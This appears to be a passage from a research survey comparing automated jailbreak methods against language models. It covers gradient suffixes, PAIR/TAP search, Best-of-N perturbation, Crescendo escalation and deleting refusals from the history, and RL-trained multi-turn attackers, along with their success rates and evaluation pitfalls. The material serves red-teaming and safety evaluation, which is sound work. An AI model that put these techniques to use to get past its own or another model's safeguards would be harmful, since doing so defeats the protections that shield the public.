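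Supporters argue that one successful prompt is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. If a single message gets a chatbot to write working ransomware, the developer has to fix that whether or not a conversation would also have worked. But a low success rate doesn't show that the safeguard works, because the search for prompts may just have been weak. The argument for single prompts therefore depends on how good the search is.

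HarmBench is the usual list of requests. Mazeika and colleagues designed it for breadth, comparability and robust scoring, and first used it to test 18 attack methods against 33 models. Earlier datasets often mixed prompts from different sources and used improvised measures. Srivastava and colleagues credit HarmBench with introducing a stated threat model, a taxonomy of behaviours and reproducible scoring in their place.

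The methods in this section are also the single-turn baselines in most comparisons with multi-turn attacks. *Not All Turns Matter*, for instance, uses PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo and Jailbreak-R1. If researchers run these baselines badly, the comparisons will overstate the benefit of using multiple turns.

### Searching with gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Write *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of an agreeing opening. GCG tries to minimise

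$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Zou and colleagues target only the opening because a request has many possible answers, and a model that has started to comply usually continues.

At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement token would lower *L* at each position in the suffix. It then calculates *L* exactly for a random sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the best. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, considered replacements at only one position per step. On a test of making Vicuna 7B output specific harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%.

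GCG needs white-box access, and a standard run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step makes 256,000 queries per request. Zou and colleagues attacked closed models by optimising one suffix on several open models and many requests at once, then trying it on the closed ones. In 2023 these suffixes worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% of requests to Claude.

That success did not last. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tested GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna for 50 requests. Four worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. They suggest that developers had updated their models to resist GCG, and that strings without natural meaning transfer poorly. Filters can also detect such strings easily.

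### Rewriting the prompt from the replies

Chao and colleagues designed PAIR to find readable prompts with far fewer queries and without access to the model's internals. For each request, PAIR runs thirty searches of at most three steps each, sending the target up to 90 messages. It met 48% of the goals on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro, but only 4% on Llama 2 and none on Claude 2.

The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers to successful searches, which took an average of 23.7 queries against GPT-4. A failed search uses all 90 allowed queries. Counting both, PAIR sent GPT-4 about 58 queries per goal, or 121 for each goal it met. That is still a tiny fraction of the number GCG needs.

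TAP, the method in *Tree of Attacks*, adds branching and pruning to PAIR. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer make the original request, and the target answers each of the rest with no conversation history. The evaluator then scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search; otherwise, TAP keeps the ten best prompts for the next round. TAP sends the target at most 340 messages in ten rounds, with up to 4 in the first round, 16 in the second, and 40 in each later round.

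On GPT-4, TAP met 90% of 50 goals with an average of 28.8 messages, while PAIR met 60% with 39.6. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP met 60% and PAIR 24%, but TAP used twice as many messages.

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested the method without branching and then without pruning, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times to make up for its smaller size. Without pruning, success fell to 72% and the number of messages more than doubled. Pruning raises the success rate because only ten prompts survive each round, and without it a prompt that has drifted to a harmless subject can take the place of one that is still aimed at the goal.

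### Random changes and stored strategies

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that an attack can work without an attacker model. Their software randomly changes characters in a request and sends each version separately, stopping when the judge counts a reply as a success or after *N* versions. It needs only the target's replies and doesn't use them to choose later changes.

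"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 HarmBench requests and included a hand check of every reply that the judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes. When the attack tried randomly altered versions of each request, the model answered 41% of the requests within 100 versions and 78% within 10,000.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so Best-of-N finds lucky draws more than dependable prompts. That is enough for an attacker who needs one answer, but it gives a developer a poor test case for the next version of the model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that *N* is meaningful only if the draws are different attempts. A hundred draws count as one attempt if neither the prompt nor the reply varies. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes Hughes and colleagues' finding that success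 follows a power law in *N*.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and keeps a record of what worked. The method starts by letting an attacker try any prompt it can generate, and keeps a log of prompts, replies and scores. A summariser model then compares pairs of entries in which one prompt scored higher than the other, and describes what the better prompt did differently. The method saves this description in its library as a strategy.

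The system stores each strategy in the library under the target's reply to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the system looks up the strategies that raised scores most in that situation. It instructs the attacker to use a very effective strategy directly, combine moderately effective ones, and avoid those that barely helped.

AutoDAN-Turbo is black-box but needs a lot of preparation. Liu and colleagues made 150 passes over 50 requests, followed by five rounds on HarmBench's 400 requests with up to 150 tries per request in each round. They then froze the strategy library and measured success, again with up to 150 tries per request. Its success rate averaged 57.7% across eight models, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming, the next best method.

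Liu and colleagues had therefore built the library using the requests in the test. They gave the other methods the same total number of iterations, which makes the comparison fairer. They also tried the library on requests from other datasets, where success fell by less than four percentage points, so most of its contents were evidently not specific to HarmBench.

### Training the attacker in advance

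Reinforcement learning, which Perez and colleagues had already used for prompt discovery, can also train an attacker in advance to pursue a given goal. But a well-defended target rejects nearly every early attempt, so the attacker rarely gets a reward to learn from. To address this, *Auto-RT* (2025) used a weakened copy of the target to guide the search for strategies.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters in three stages. It first imitated 2,000 examples of attacks, each with written reasoning. It then practised writing prompts that were varied but still asked for the stated goal, without any reward for success. In the last stage it attacked three weakened copies of a target, from the weakest to the strongest. The reward in this stage was

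$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{div}} & \text{if the judge accepts the reply} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{div}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and ranks how much a prompt differs from others written for the same goal. An unusual prompt that fails earns nothing. When Guo and colleagues trained against the original target instead of the weakened copies, rewards did not rise steadily.

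Jailbreak-R1 met 65% of HarmBench goals on average across eight models, compared with 52% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 42% for PAIR. Successful attacks took about two attempts, out of a maximum of five. However, Guo and colleagues drew some of their training goals from HarmBench, so some of the test goals may have appeared in training. They also acknowledge that Jailbreak-R1 can't adjust a prompt based on the target's reply, and that safety classifiers detect its attacks easily.

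| Method | Access needed | How it chooses the next prompt | Messages per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GCG** | Model parameters | Gradients | About 256,000 |
| **PAIR** | Replies only | Attacker reads earlier replies | Up to 90 |
| **TAP** | Replies only | Attacker branches, evaluator prunes | Up to 340 |
| **Best-of-N** | Replies only | Random changes | Up to 10,000 |
| **AutoDAN-Turbo** | Replies only | Attacker consults a library | Up to 150, after building the library |
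| **Jailbreak-R1** | Replies only | Trained attacker writes afresh | Up to 5, after training |

### How comparable the results really are

Published success rates for the same attack differ even when researchers use the same list of requests. PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 14% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 32% in Guo and colleagues', although both teams used HarmBench. Using other lists, Mehrotra and colleagues measured 0% and Chao and colleagues 4%. Researchers also choose the attacker model, the query budget and the judge, and each choice can change the result.

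The ranking of methods can also change between papers. Guo and colleagues found Jailbreak-R1 slightly ahead of AutoDAN-Turbo on Qwen2.5 7B, by 87.5% to 82.5%. *Not All Turns Matter* reports the reverse for the same target on HarmBench goals, with AutoDAN-Turbo at 71% and Jailbreak-R1 at 46%. That paper limited PAIR to five messages and AutoDAN-Turbo to two tries per attempt, so that the single-turn methods would contact the target about as often as the multi-turn ones. This is a fair way to compare attacks that contact the target only a few times, but it doesn't show what PAIR can do with 90 messages.

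A model that resists one search method may still be vulnerable to another. Mazeika and colleagues used adversarial training to produce the model R2D2. In the HarmBench results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GCG met only 5.5% of the goals on R2D2, while PAIR met 48% and TAP 61%. A developer who had tested R2D2 with GCG alone would have badly overestimated its safety.

### Three Anthropic models in 2026

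The largest recent test of these methods, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), holds more of the conditions fixed. It used HackAgent, an open-source red-teaming toolkit, to attack Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with a list of 7,826 harmful intents in ten categories. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, had used a majority of three judges and counted 1,620 successes against Opus 4.8 and 702 against Fable 5. The stricter panel confirmed 1,315 against Opus 4.8 and 620 against Fable 5.

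Franco used four families of attack. PAIR and TAP work as described above. In PAP, an attacker model rewrites the request once using a human persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority. The fourth family, h4rm3l, applies six fixed transformations, such as encoding the text or putting it in a standard role play.

All four attacks are single-turn as published. PAP and h4rm3l each send one finished message, and PAIR and TAP show the target each new prompt without the earlier ones. Franco recommends that defenders monitor multi-turn interactions, but none of these attacks relies on them.

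| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TAP** | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| **PAIR** | 7.66% (partial run) | 4.70% (partial run) | not run |
| **PAP** | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| **h4rm3l** | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| **TAP and PAP together** | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Franco concludes that adaptive search accounts for most of the remaining weakness, while safety training has nearly neutralised static obfuscation. The difference is real, but the success rates exaggerate it because they count attempts differently. Each h4rm3l attempt is a single message, and each intent received six. Each TAP attempt is a whole search of up to 24 messages under the study's settings. If h4rm3l's 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were all on different intents, it succeeded on 1.0% of the intents. TAP's success rate would then be about eight times h4rm3l's, rather than about fifty times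 as in the table.

Adaptation may also matter less than the study suggests. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of three rounds, before an attacker following the published algorithm has received any reply. PAP doesn't use replies at all, and it did nearly as well as TAP against Fable 5.1. Much of the advantage over h4rm3l probably comes from writing a new prompt for each request instead of applying a standard disguise.

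The six transformations in h4rm3l do not represent every static attack, either. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) also says that many static attacks no longer work on frontier models, but it reports success rates of 72% to 86% for a new one against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, mainly because PAP's success rate rose eighteenfold. Some of that rise may be due to the attacker, since Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a better attacker should have helped TAP and PAP about equally, and TAP's rate less than doubled. But PAP gets only one try, so it may depend more on how well the attacker writes.

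Refusals explain part of the remaining difference. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that received a non-empty response, TAP succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty response still protects the public, but Fable 5 could lose much of its lead under TAP if Anthropic made it less inclined to refuse.

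The judges saw only replies that a first scorer had flagged, so the study may have missed some successes. The study also tested the models without the output filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would stop some of these attacks.

### Harms that nobody put on the list

Critics object that a fixed list tests only for harms that someone has already thought of. In Franco's list, for example, the size of each subcategory reflects how many harms of that type people have documented. Rahn and colleagues found a failure that probably no one would have thought to list, in which Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China.

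Supporters can answer that a list of requests specifies what the attacker wants but leaves open how to get it, and two methods have found unexpected ways to do so. AutoDAN-Turbo began with an empty library of strategies and collected 73 in one setup. Best-of-N showed that models were sensitive to trivial changes in spelling, which few people would have thought to test.

A long list can also show weaknesses that nobody predicted. Across TAP and PAP, Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation, and Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware. Fable 5 had the best overall rate but failed on 21.7% of attempts involving misinformation, more than either other model. Franco had to come up with the categories but did not need to predict where each model would fail.

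When prompt discovery turns up a new kind of harm, developers can also add it to the list of goals and test every later model for it. But someone has to find the harm first, and an attacker with a fixed goal is unlikely to notice a model that gives bad advice to a user who asked for nothing harmful, because no adversarial goal describes that failure.

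## The case for pursuing a goal through a conversation

PAIR and TAP send each prompt to the target in a new chat, so they don't test what happens when someone who gets a vague answer asks for more detail. Supporters of conversational attacks want automated attackers to talk to models as ordinary users do. Pavlova and colleagues argue that few users know much about adversarial machine learning, but that many have seen jailbreaking techniques online and can try several of them in one chat.

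A conversation also lets an attacker split a harmful request across messages that each look harmless, as in the four-turn attack on the online shop. An attacker who reads the replies can drop an approach that isn't working.

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a single-turn attack is a conversation with one turn. An attacker allowed several turns can therefore in principle do everything a single-turn attacker can, though in practice it may do worse because every extra turn multiplies the number of possible conversations it has to search.

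*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) gives a more practical reason for automating these attacks. A developer can't easily test for conversational failures with a fixed list of messages, because each message depends on the target's previous reply.

### Messages written in advance and messages written in reply

As before, $H_t$ is the conversation up to and including turn *t*, and each turn adds a message $q_t$ and a reply $r_t$ to it. An online attacker *A* with goal *g* writes each message after reading the history so far. An offline attacker writes all its messages before the conversation starts:

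$$\text{online: } q_t \sim A(\cdot \mid g, H_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad \text{offline: } (q_1,\dots,q_T) \sim A(\cdot \mid g)$$

If the shop's bot declines to discuss staff purchases in the second turn, an online attacker can try another subject, but an offline attacker sends its third message even if that message no longer makes sense.

Offline attacks have a smaller space to search than online attacks. If an attacker considers four possible messages at each of five turns, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and an online attacker must also account for the different replies each message could receive. Feng and colleagues, who call the two approaches "closed-loop" and "open-loop", chose offline planning for this reason.

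The attacker and the target don't always have the same history. The attacker's history includes the goal and may include private notes. In some methods, it also includes messages the attacker has deleted from the target's history.

### Escalating from the target's own words

Russinovich and colleagues introduced Crescendo, an online attack that opens with a general question about a subject related to the goal, then asks the target to develop parts of its own replies, moving closer to the goal each time. They compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

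Russinovich and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama 2 70B with a mild task, getting the model to use a swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general and the second about the particular word. The third asked the model to write a paragraph using the word, but referred to the word only as "it". They estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

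After the first two messages, the model complied with the third 99.9% of the time. Without the first message, the rate was 17.3%. When the third message named the word instead of referring back to it, the rate fell below 1%, even with the same earlier messages. The attack therefore seems to depend on the model having produced the sensitive material itself. This is good evidence for the idea, but it comes from one task on one old model, and the first word of a reply only roughly indicates what follows.

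To automate Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 write each message using a log of its earlier questions and summaries of the replies. One judge model decides whether the latest reply completes the task. A second checks the first judge's reasoning, because GPT-4 sometimes stated that a reply completed the task but did not mark it as a success, citing unsafe content.

A third judge checks for refusals. When it finds one, the program deletes the refused question from the target's history and tries a different one, up to ten times. The target then has no record of having refused. Users can do the same in any chat service that lets them edit and resubmit a message.

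The program attempted each of 50 harmful requests in ten separate runs of up to ten rounds. Against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests (an ASR@10 of 98%). Against Gemini Pro, 82.6% of runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded for every request. On GPT-4, Crescendo's success rate was 16 to 34 percentage points higher than those of other methods. The abstract reports this advantage as 29% to 61% because it expresses the gaps as shares of Crescendo's own rate.

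Russinovich and Salem (2025) acknowledge in *Crescendo* that the attack doesn't work on systems that keep no conversation history. They also say that the only defence they knew of against multi-turn jailbreaks was output filters, which read what the model has written. When the original team ran the attack by hand on Google's Gemini service, an output filter caught the result in two of ten tasks.

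Defences designed for single prompts may not help much against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a test of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the internal states associated with harmful text. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, but that rate is uncertain because the researchers found that it didn't always follow their definition of success. They then repeated five attacks by hand and confirmed the weakness was real.

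### Choosing techniques and planning ahead

Crescendo uses one attack technique, whereas GOAT, which Pavlova and colleagues built at Meta, lets the attacker choose among seven. The attacker's instructions include each technique's name, definition and examples. Some techniques are meant to control how a reply begins, some surround the harmful request with harmless tasks, and others put the request in a fictional setting.

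At each turn, the attacker writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about whether the conversation is getting closer to the goal, a strategy, and a reply that carries out that strategy. The attacker sends only this reply to the target. Adding a new technique requires a short description and no further training.

In October 2024, GOAT reached an ASR@10 of 97% on Llama 3.1 8B and 88% on GPT-4-Turbo, using 100 goals and conversations of at most five turns. Both GOAT and Crescendo used the same attacker model, and GOAT beat Crescendo on every target. However, the five-turn limit favoured GOAT because Crescendo escalates slowly and needed more turns to reach its best results. Pavlova and colleagues set the limit to fit Llama 2 7B, which had the smallest context window of the targets.

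GOAT decides on one message at a time. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, instead plan the whole conversation and then revise the plan as replies come in. Their system divides the work among four agents:

- The planner writes several plans for each goal. Each plan has a persona, a context, an approach and an outline of the turns, and the planner sees its earlier plans so that it can make the next ones different.
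- The attacker follows a plan, adapting each message to the conversation so far.
- The verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance.
- The optimizer rewrites a message when the score drops.

If a plan runs out before the verifier gives a 5, the planner extends it, up to the limit on turns.

X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. These rates are closer to an ASR@10 than to an ASR@1, because a goal counts as met if any of ten plans works. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system needed a larger setup, with up to 50 plans of ten turns each, to reach 96.2%. Against a version of Llama 3 8B safety-trained on conversational attacks, success rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, and did not rise further with fifty.

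*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) describes ActorBreaker, which other papers call ActorAttack. The attacker picks an "actor", a person or thing connected with a harmful subject, and plans a series of questions leading from it to the goal. The idea of actors comes from actor-network theory, a sociological approach that studies people and objects as parts of the same network. Each actor suggests a different route, so one goal yields many plans, and the questions look innocent because they are about the actor.

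ActorBreaker succeeded 28.0% of the time against a model with circuit breakers trained on single-turn data. Adding conversational attacks to the training data reduced the success rate to 16.5%. Developers can therefore make such attacks less effective if they have examples to train on.

### Does the attacker have to be unsafe?

One objection to these methods is that they need an attacker model that will write harmful messages. GOAT's attacker is a "helpful-only" model, which Meta had trained to answer borderline requests regardless of safety. Most outside testers have no such model. Pavlova and colleagues say that GOAT's success is closely tied to the attacker's abilities, and that a model with strong safety training, such as Llama 2 70B, would be less likely to act as the attacker.

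Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, tested whether ordinary models could carry out conversational red teaming without extra training. The IBM team used Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo as both attackers and targets. A judge scored replies to 100 harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the average highest score reached in five turns or attempts when each model attacked itself.

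| Tactic | Average score | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the harmful question directly | 1.07 | not comparable |
| Ask it, then keep requesting a different answer | 1.23 | 10 |
| Open with the question, then converse | 1.52 | 14 |
| Converse, hiding the goal at first | 1.74 | 15 |
| Send single prompts, revising after each reply | 1.84 | 15 |
| Hide the goal, and try five messages at every turn | 2.07 | 75 |

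Ordinary models did not refuse to attack, and their attacks worked better when they could hide the goal at the start. Turns after the third or fourth added little. But a score of 2 means a cautious reply with a warning or general information, so the average attack achieved little.

The results in the table don't clearly favour conversation either. With the same number of calls, revised single prompts did slightly better than a conversation in which the attacker hid its goal. The best tactic was conversational, but it used five times as many calls. Mixtral was the most effective attacker and the easiest target. This fits the suspicion that safety training makes a model a worse attacker, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

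Later results leave less doubt that ordinary models can carry out these attacks. X-Teaming uses GPT-4o as its planner and Qwen 2.5 32B as its attacker, neither specially trained for the purpose. Researchers can also fine-tune a small open model until it stops refusing to attack, and the trained attackers described below all use models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. This answers the objection for developers, but it also means that malicious users don't need an unusual model. Faced with that risk, Kour and colleagues withheld their attack code, while Feng and colleagues published theirs.

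### Learning from whole conversations

GOAT and X-Teaming depend on instructions that people wrote. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train attacker models to find their own strategies. This is harder for conversations than for single prompts because an attack may succeed only after several messages that received no reward.

In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) present a system called DialTree. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 397 example attacks with written reasoning, partly to stop it from refusing. They then trained it on 500 goals against a much smaller target, Llama 3.2 1B.

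During this training, the attacker writes four different messages at each point in a conversation. The target answers each one, creating four branches. The program removes any branch in which the attacker's output is malformed or strays from the goal. If too many branches remain, it keeps a random selection. A conversation earns a reward of 1 if a guard model (a classifier that detects unsafe text) flags any reply, and 0 otherwise. Because many branches share the same opening, the attacker can learn which continuation of a given conversation works best.

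DialTree uses a common training method called GRPO, which compares each conversation with others for the same goal:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of conversation *i*. If two conversations out of eight succeed, each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the messages in the successful conversations and less likely to write those in the failed ones.

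At first this rule raised the attacker's share of malformed outputs from almost zero to over 70%. Failed conversations contain the same formatting markers as successful ones, and training penalised the markers along with everything else. The team fixed this by exempting the markers from the penalty.

In tests on 200 HarmBench goals, DialTree had one conversation of up to five turns per goal and didn't use the tree. Its attack success rate (ASR@1) averaged 81.5% across twelve target models, including 86% on GPT-4o and 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The "44.2%" improvement over the best earlier method reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points.

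Removing the tree lowered success on three targets by about 10 points, and removing the pruning lowered it by 25 points. The results also support the claim that later turns matter. The target gave a fully harmful reply in 26.1% of conversations at the first turn and in 60% at the fourth, after which the rate levelled off. Training with seven turns gave slightly worse results than training with five, perhaps because the reward arrived too late to be informative.

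### Separating strategy from wording

A DialTree attacker chooses what to do and how to say it in one step. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses hierarchical reinforcement learning to split these decisions between two policies. The high-level policy is given the conversation and the goal, and chooses a guide, such as a persona to adopt. The low-level policy writes the message and is given the conversation and the guide, but not the goal.

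The high-level policy learns to maximise a value that looks beyond the current turn:

$$h(r_t) - h(q_t) + \gamma\,V(H_t, g)$$

The guard model's score *h* is the probability that a text is unsafe in its context. The first two terms reward a harmful reply to a harmless-looking message. *V* estimates the reward from the rest of the conversation, and γ reduces the weight of later turns. Suppose γ is 0.9. If a mild question scores 0.1 and the reply scores 0.2, the immediate gain is only 0.1. But if the exchange also raises *V* to 0.8, the total value is 0.82. If a blunt demand scores 0.9, the refusal scores 0 and *V* is then 0.1, the total value is −0.81. The attacker can therefore learn to send harmless messages that lead to harmful replies later.

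The low-level policy requires information about which words made a message work, so Belaire and colleagues remove words and measure how much the score changes. They also remove words in pairs, because one harmful word can hide the effect of removing another. In their example, a sentence about leading a mutiny and stealing a ship still sounds hostile if only one of the two verbs is removed.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, the full system succeeded on 75.2% of goals within five turns, compared with 31.2% for the low-level policy alone. The paper calls this measure ASR@5, where the 5 refers to turns in one conversation rather than separate attempts. In these tests, the target received only the latest message. When it received the whole conversation, the full system's success rate fell to 62.5%. Several other methods dropped far more, including WildTeaming, which combines known tactics into single prompts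 and fell from 65.0% to 10.3%.

A target that remembers the conversation can therefore be harder to attack, since a model that has just refused one request may be more likely to refuse the next. But on GPT-5.4-mini, the newest target in this group of papers, the hierarchical attacker did better when the target could see the full history, at 41.0% compared with 35.0%. The best of the other methods reached 20.0%. Belaire and colleagues conclude that tests should always give the target its full history. That seems right for chatbots, which normally have it.

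### Which turns deserve the credit

When a five-turn attack succeeds, standard GRPO rewards all five messages equally, although some may have contributed nothing. *Not All Turns Matter* measures how common such messages are by removing one earlier turn at a time from a finished conversation, keeping the attacker's last message and having the target answer it again.

In successful attacks, the paper calls 52.9% of the turns redundant because the result was still unsafe after they were removed. The other 47.1% were critical. In failed attacks, removing 94.1% of the turns made no difference. Removing the remaining 5.9% turned the failure into a success, because those turns had made the target more likely to respond safely.

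The figures are approximate. A target may answer differently the second time by chance, which can make a turn look critical when it isn't. Also, if two turns supply the same background, removing one turn at a time makes each look redundant, even if the attack needs one of them. Belaire and colleagues avoid this problem by removing words in pairs.

The paper's method, TRACE, uses the same test to share out the reward. For each turn before the last in a successful attack, it calculates how far the harm score falls without that turn. It then turns these differences into weights $w_t$ that add up to 1 and multiplies the usual credit for each turn by

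$$m_t = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,w_t$$

where *T* is the number of turns and λ sets how far the credit departs from equal shares. Take a four-turn attack with λ at 0.5 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first three turns. Their multipliers are 1.4, 0.95 and 0.65. The last turn keeps a multiplier of 1, so the average doesn't change.

Failed attacks need another rule, since removing turns from them rarely has any effect. TRACE compares each message with what successful attackers tend to write at that stage, which is usually safe at first and more harmful later. A message loses credit if it is unusually harmful or tame for its stage, or too far from the goal. TRACE also penalises any message that draws a refusal. How much a refusal matters depends on the target. Attackers often recovered from an early refusal by Qwen 2.5 7B, but seldom from one by gpt-oss-20b.

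An attacker with only 3 billion parameters, trained with standard GRPO, reached an average ASR@1 of 72.4% over three targets and three lists of goals. Crediting the turns in successful attacks raised the average to 77.5%. Adding the rule for failed attacks raised it to 81.6%, and adding the penalty for refusals raised it to 85.0%. The paper's best result, 87.1%, came from training one attacker against two targets at once, so better credit assignment does not explain all of its lead over earlier methods.

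The credits can also help defenders, because they mark the harmless-looking turns that made an attack possible. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to respond more carefully both at those turns and at the final request. The average success rate of three conversational attacks fell from 58.6% to 9.0%, and the model's scores on general tests hardly changed.

### Keeping to the goal

A conversation can also move away from the attacker's goal. If the target deflects a question and the attacker follows the new subject, the discussion can become harmless within a few turns. Feng and colleagues call this intent drift. In one of their examples, ActorAttack started from a request for help with identity theft and ended by asking how a famous fraudster had influenced modern security practices.

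Drift can make an attack look much more successful than it is. When Feng and colleagues ran ActorAttack against gpt-oss-20b, the model answered without refusing in 88.3% of cases. A judge that checked whether the reply met the original request counted only 6.5% as successes.

Their own system, SEMA, avoids one cause of drift by planning offline, since an attacker that can't read the replies can't follow a deflection. It first fine-tunes a model on the model's own attack plans so that it produces complete plans without refusing. Reinforcement learning then improves the plans. In this stage, the program sends each plan to a training target and scores the final reply $r_T$ with

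$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Alignment}(r_T, g)\,\big[\mathrm{Risk}(r_T) + \mathrm{Detail}(r_T)\big]$$

All three scores run from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.8 for both risk and detail earns 0.72 if its alignment with the goal is 0.9, but only 0.08 if its alignment is 0.1. SEMA writes its messages without using the replies, but it learns from them during training, as other attackers do.

Removing the alignment score reduced average success from 67.5% to 50.4%. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions. The target never refused them, but no attack succeeded.

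SEMA's ASR@1 averaged 80.1% over three targets on AdvBench, an older list of 520 harmful requests. The best earlier method, a single-turn attack, reached 46.2%, and the best earlier conversational method, Crescendo, reached 39.9%. Feng and colleagues trained SEMA on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so its 75.0% on HarmBench is a better guide to how it handles new goals. Against gpt-oss-20b, its success rate on HarmBench was 15.1% or 39.0%, depending on the judge.

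These results don't show that attackers do better without reading the replies. Feng and colleagues let most of the online methods converse with GPT-4.1-mini, then replayed the resulting messages to the other targets, so those methods couldn't adapt to the other targets' replies. They could adapt to GPT-4.1-mini's, and SEMA still led Crescendo on that target by 83.3% to 48.5%. But only SEMA had a trained attacker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning offline. DialTree and TRACE show that a trained attacker can read the replies and still keep to its goal, if training discards or penalises messages that drift from it.

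| Method | When it writes its messages | Attacker | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crescendo** | After each reply | GPT-4 | 98% on GPT-4 (ASR@10) |
| **GOAT** | After each reply | Helpful-only model | 88% on GPT-4-Turbo (ASR@10) |
| **X-Teaming** | From a plan that it revises | Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.3% on GPT-4o (any of ten plans) |
| **DialTree** | After each reply | Trained, 8 billion parameters | 81.5% over twelve targets (ASR@1) |
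| **SEMA** | All in advance | Trained, 8 billion parameters | 75.0% over three targets (ASR@1) |
| **Hierarchical** | After each reply | Trained, 8 billion parameters | 41.0% on GPT-5.4-mini (five turns) |
| **TRACE** | After each reply | Trained, 3 billion parameters | 87.1% over three targets (ASR@1) |

These results don't rank the methods, because the goals, judges and numbers of attempts differ.

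### What a conversation costs

Testing conversations takes many model calls. Crescendo's ten runs of ten rounds can require as many as 100 rounds per goal, and a judge has to read the replies along the way. X-Teaming's ten plans of seven turns can use 70 messages before the optimizer rewrites any of them. A developer could use the same number of calls to test many more single prompts.

Researchers have found several ways to run multi-turn attacks with fewer model calls. In GOAT, the attacker assesses progress itself, so the method needs no separate judge during the conversation and makes about a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo. DialTree builds its tree only in training. At test time it sends at most five messages per goal, while PAIR and TAP used around 40 in the same comparison. Short conversations also seem to be enough for most purposes. X-Teaming's successful attacks took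 about four turns, and TRACE passed an 80% success rate on gpt-oss-20b within four.

Part of this saving comes from not counting the many thousands of messages that a trained attacker has already sent to a training target. Training reduces the total number of messages only if the developer uses the attacker repeatedly, and an attacker trained on one model may not suit the next. A TRACE attacker trained only on gpt-oss-20b succeeded 56.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 79.7% for an attacker trained on Llama itself and 84.5% for one trained on both models.

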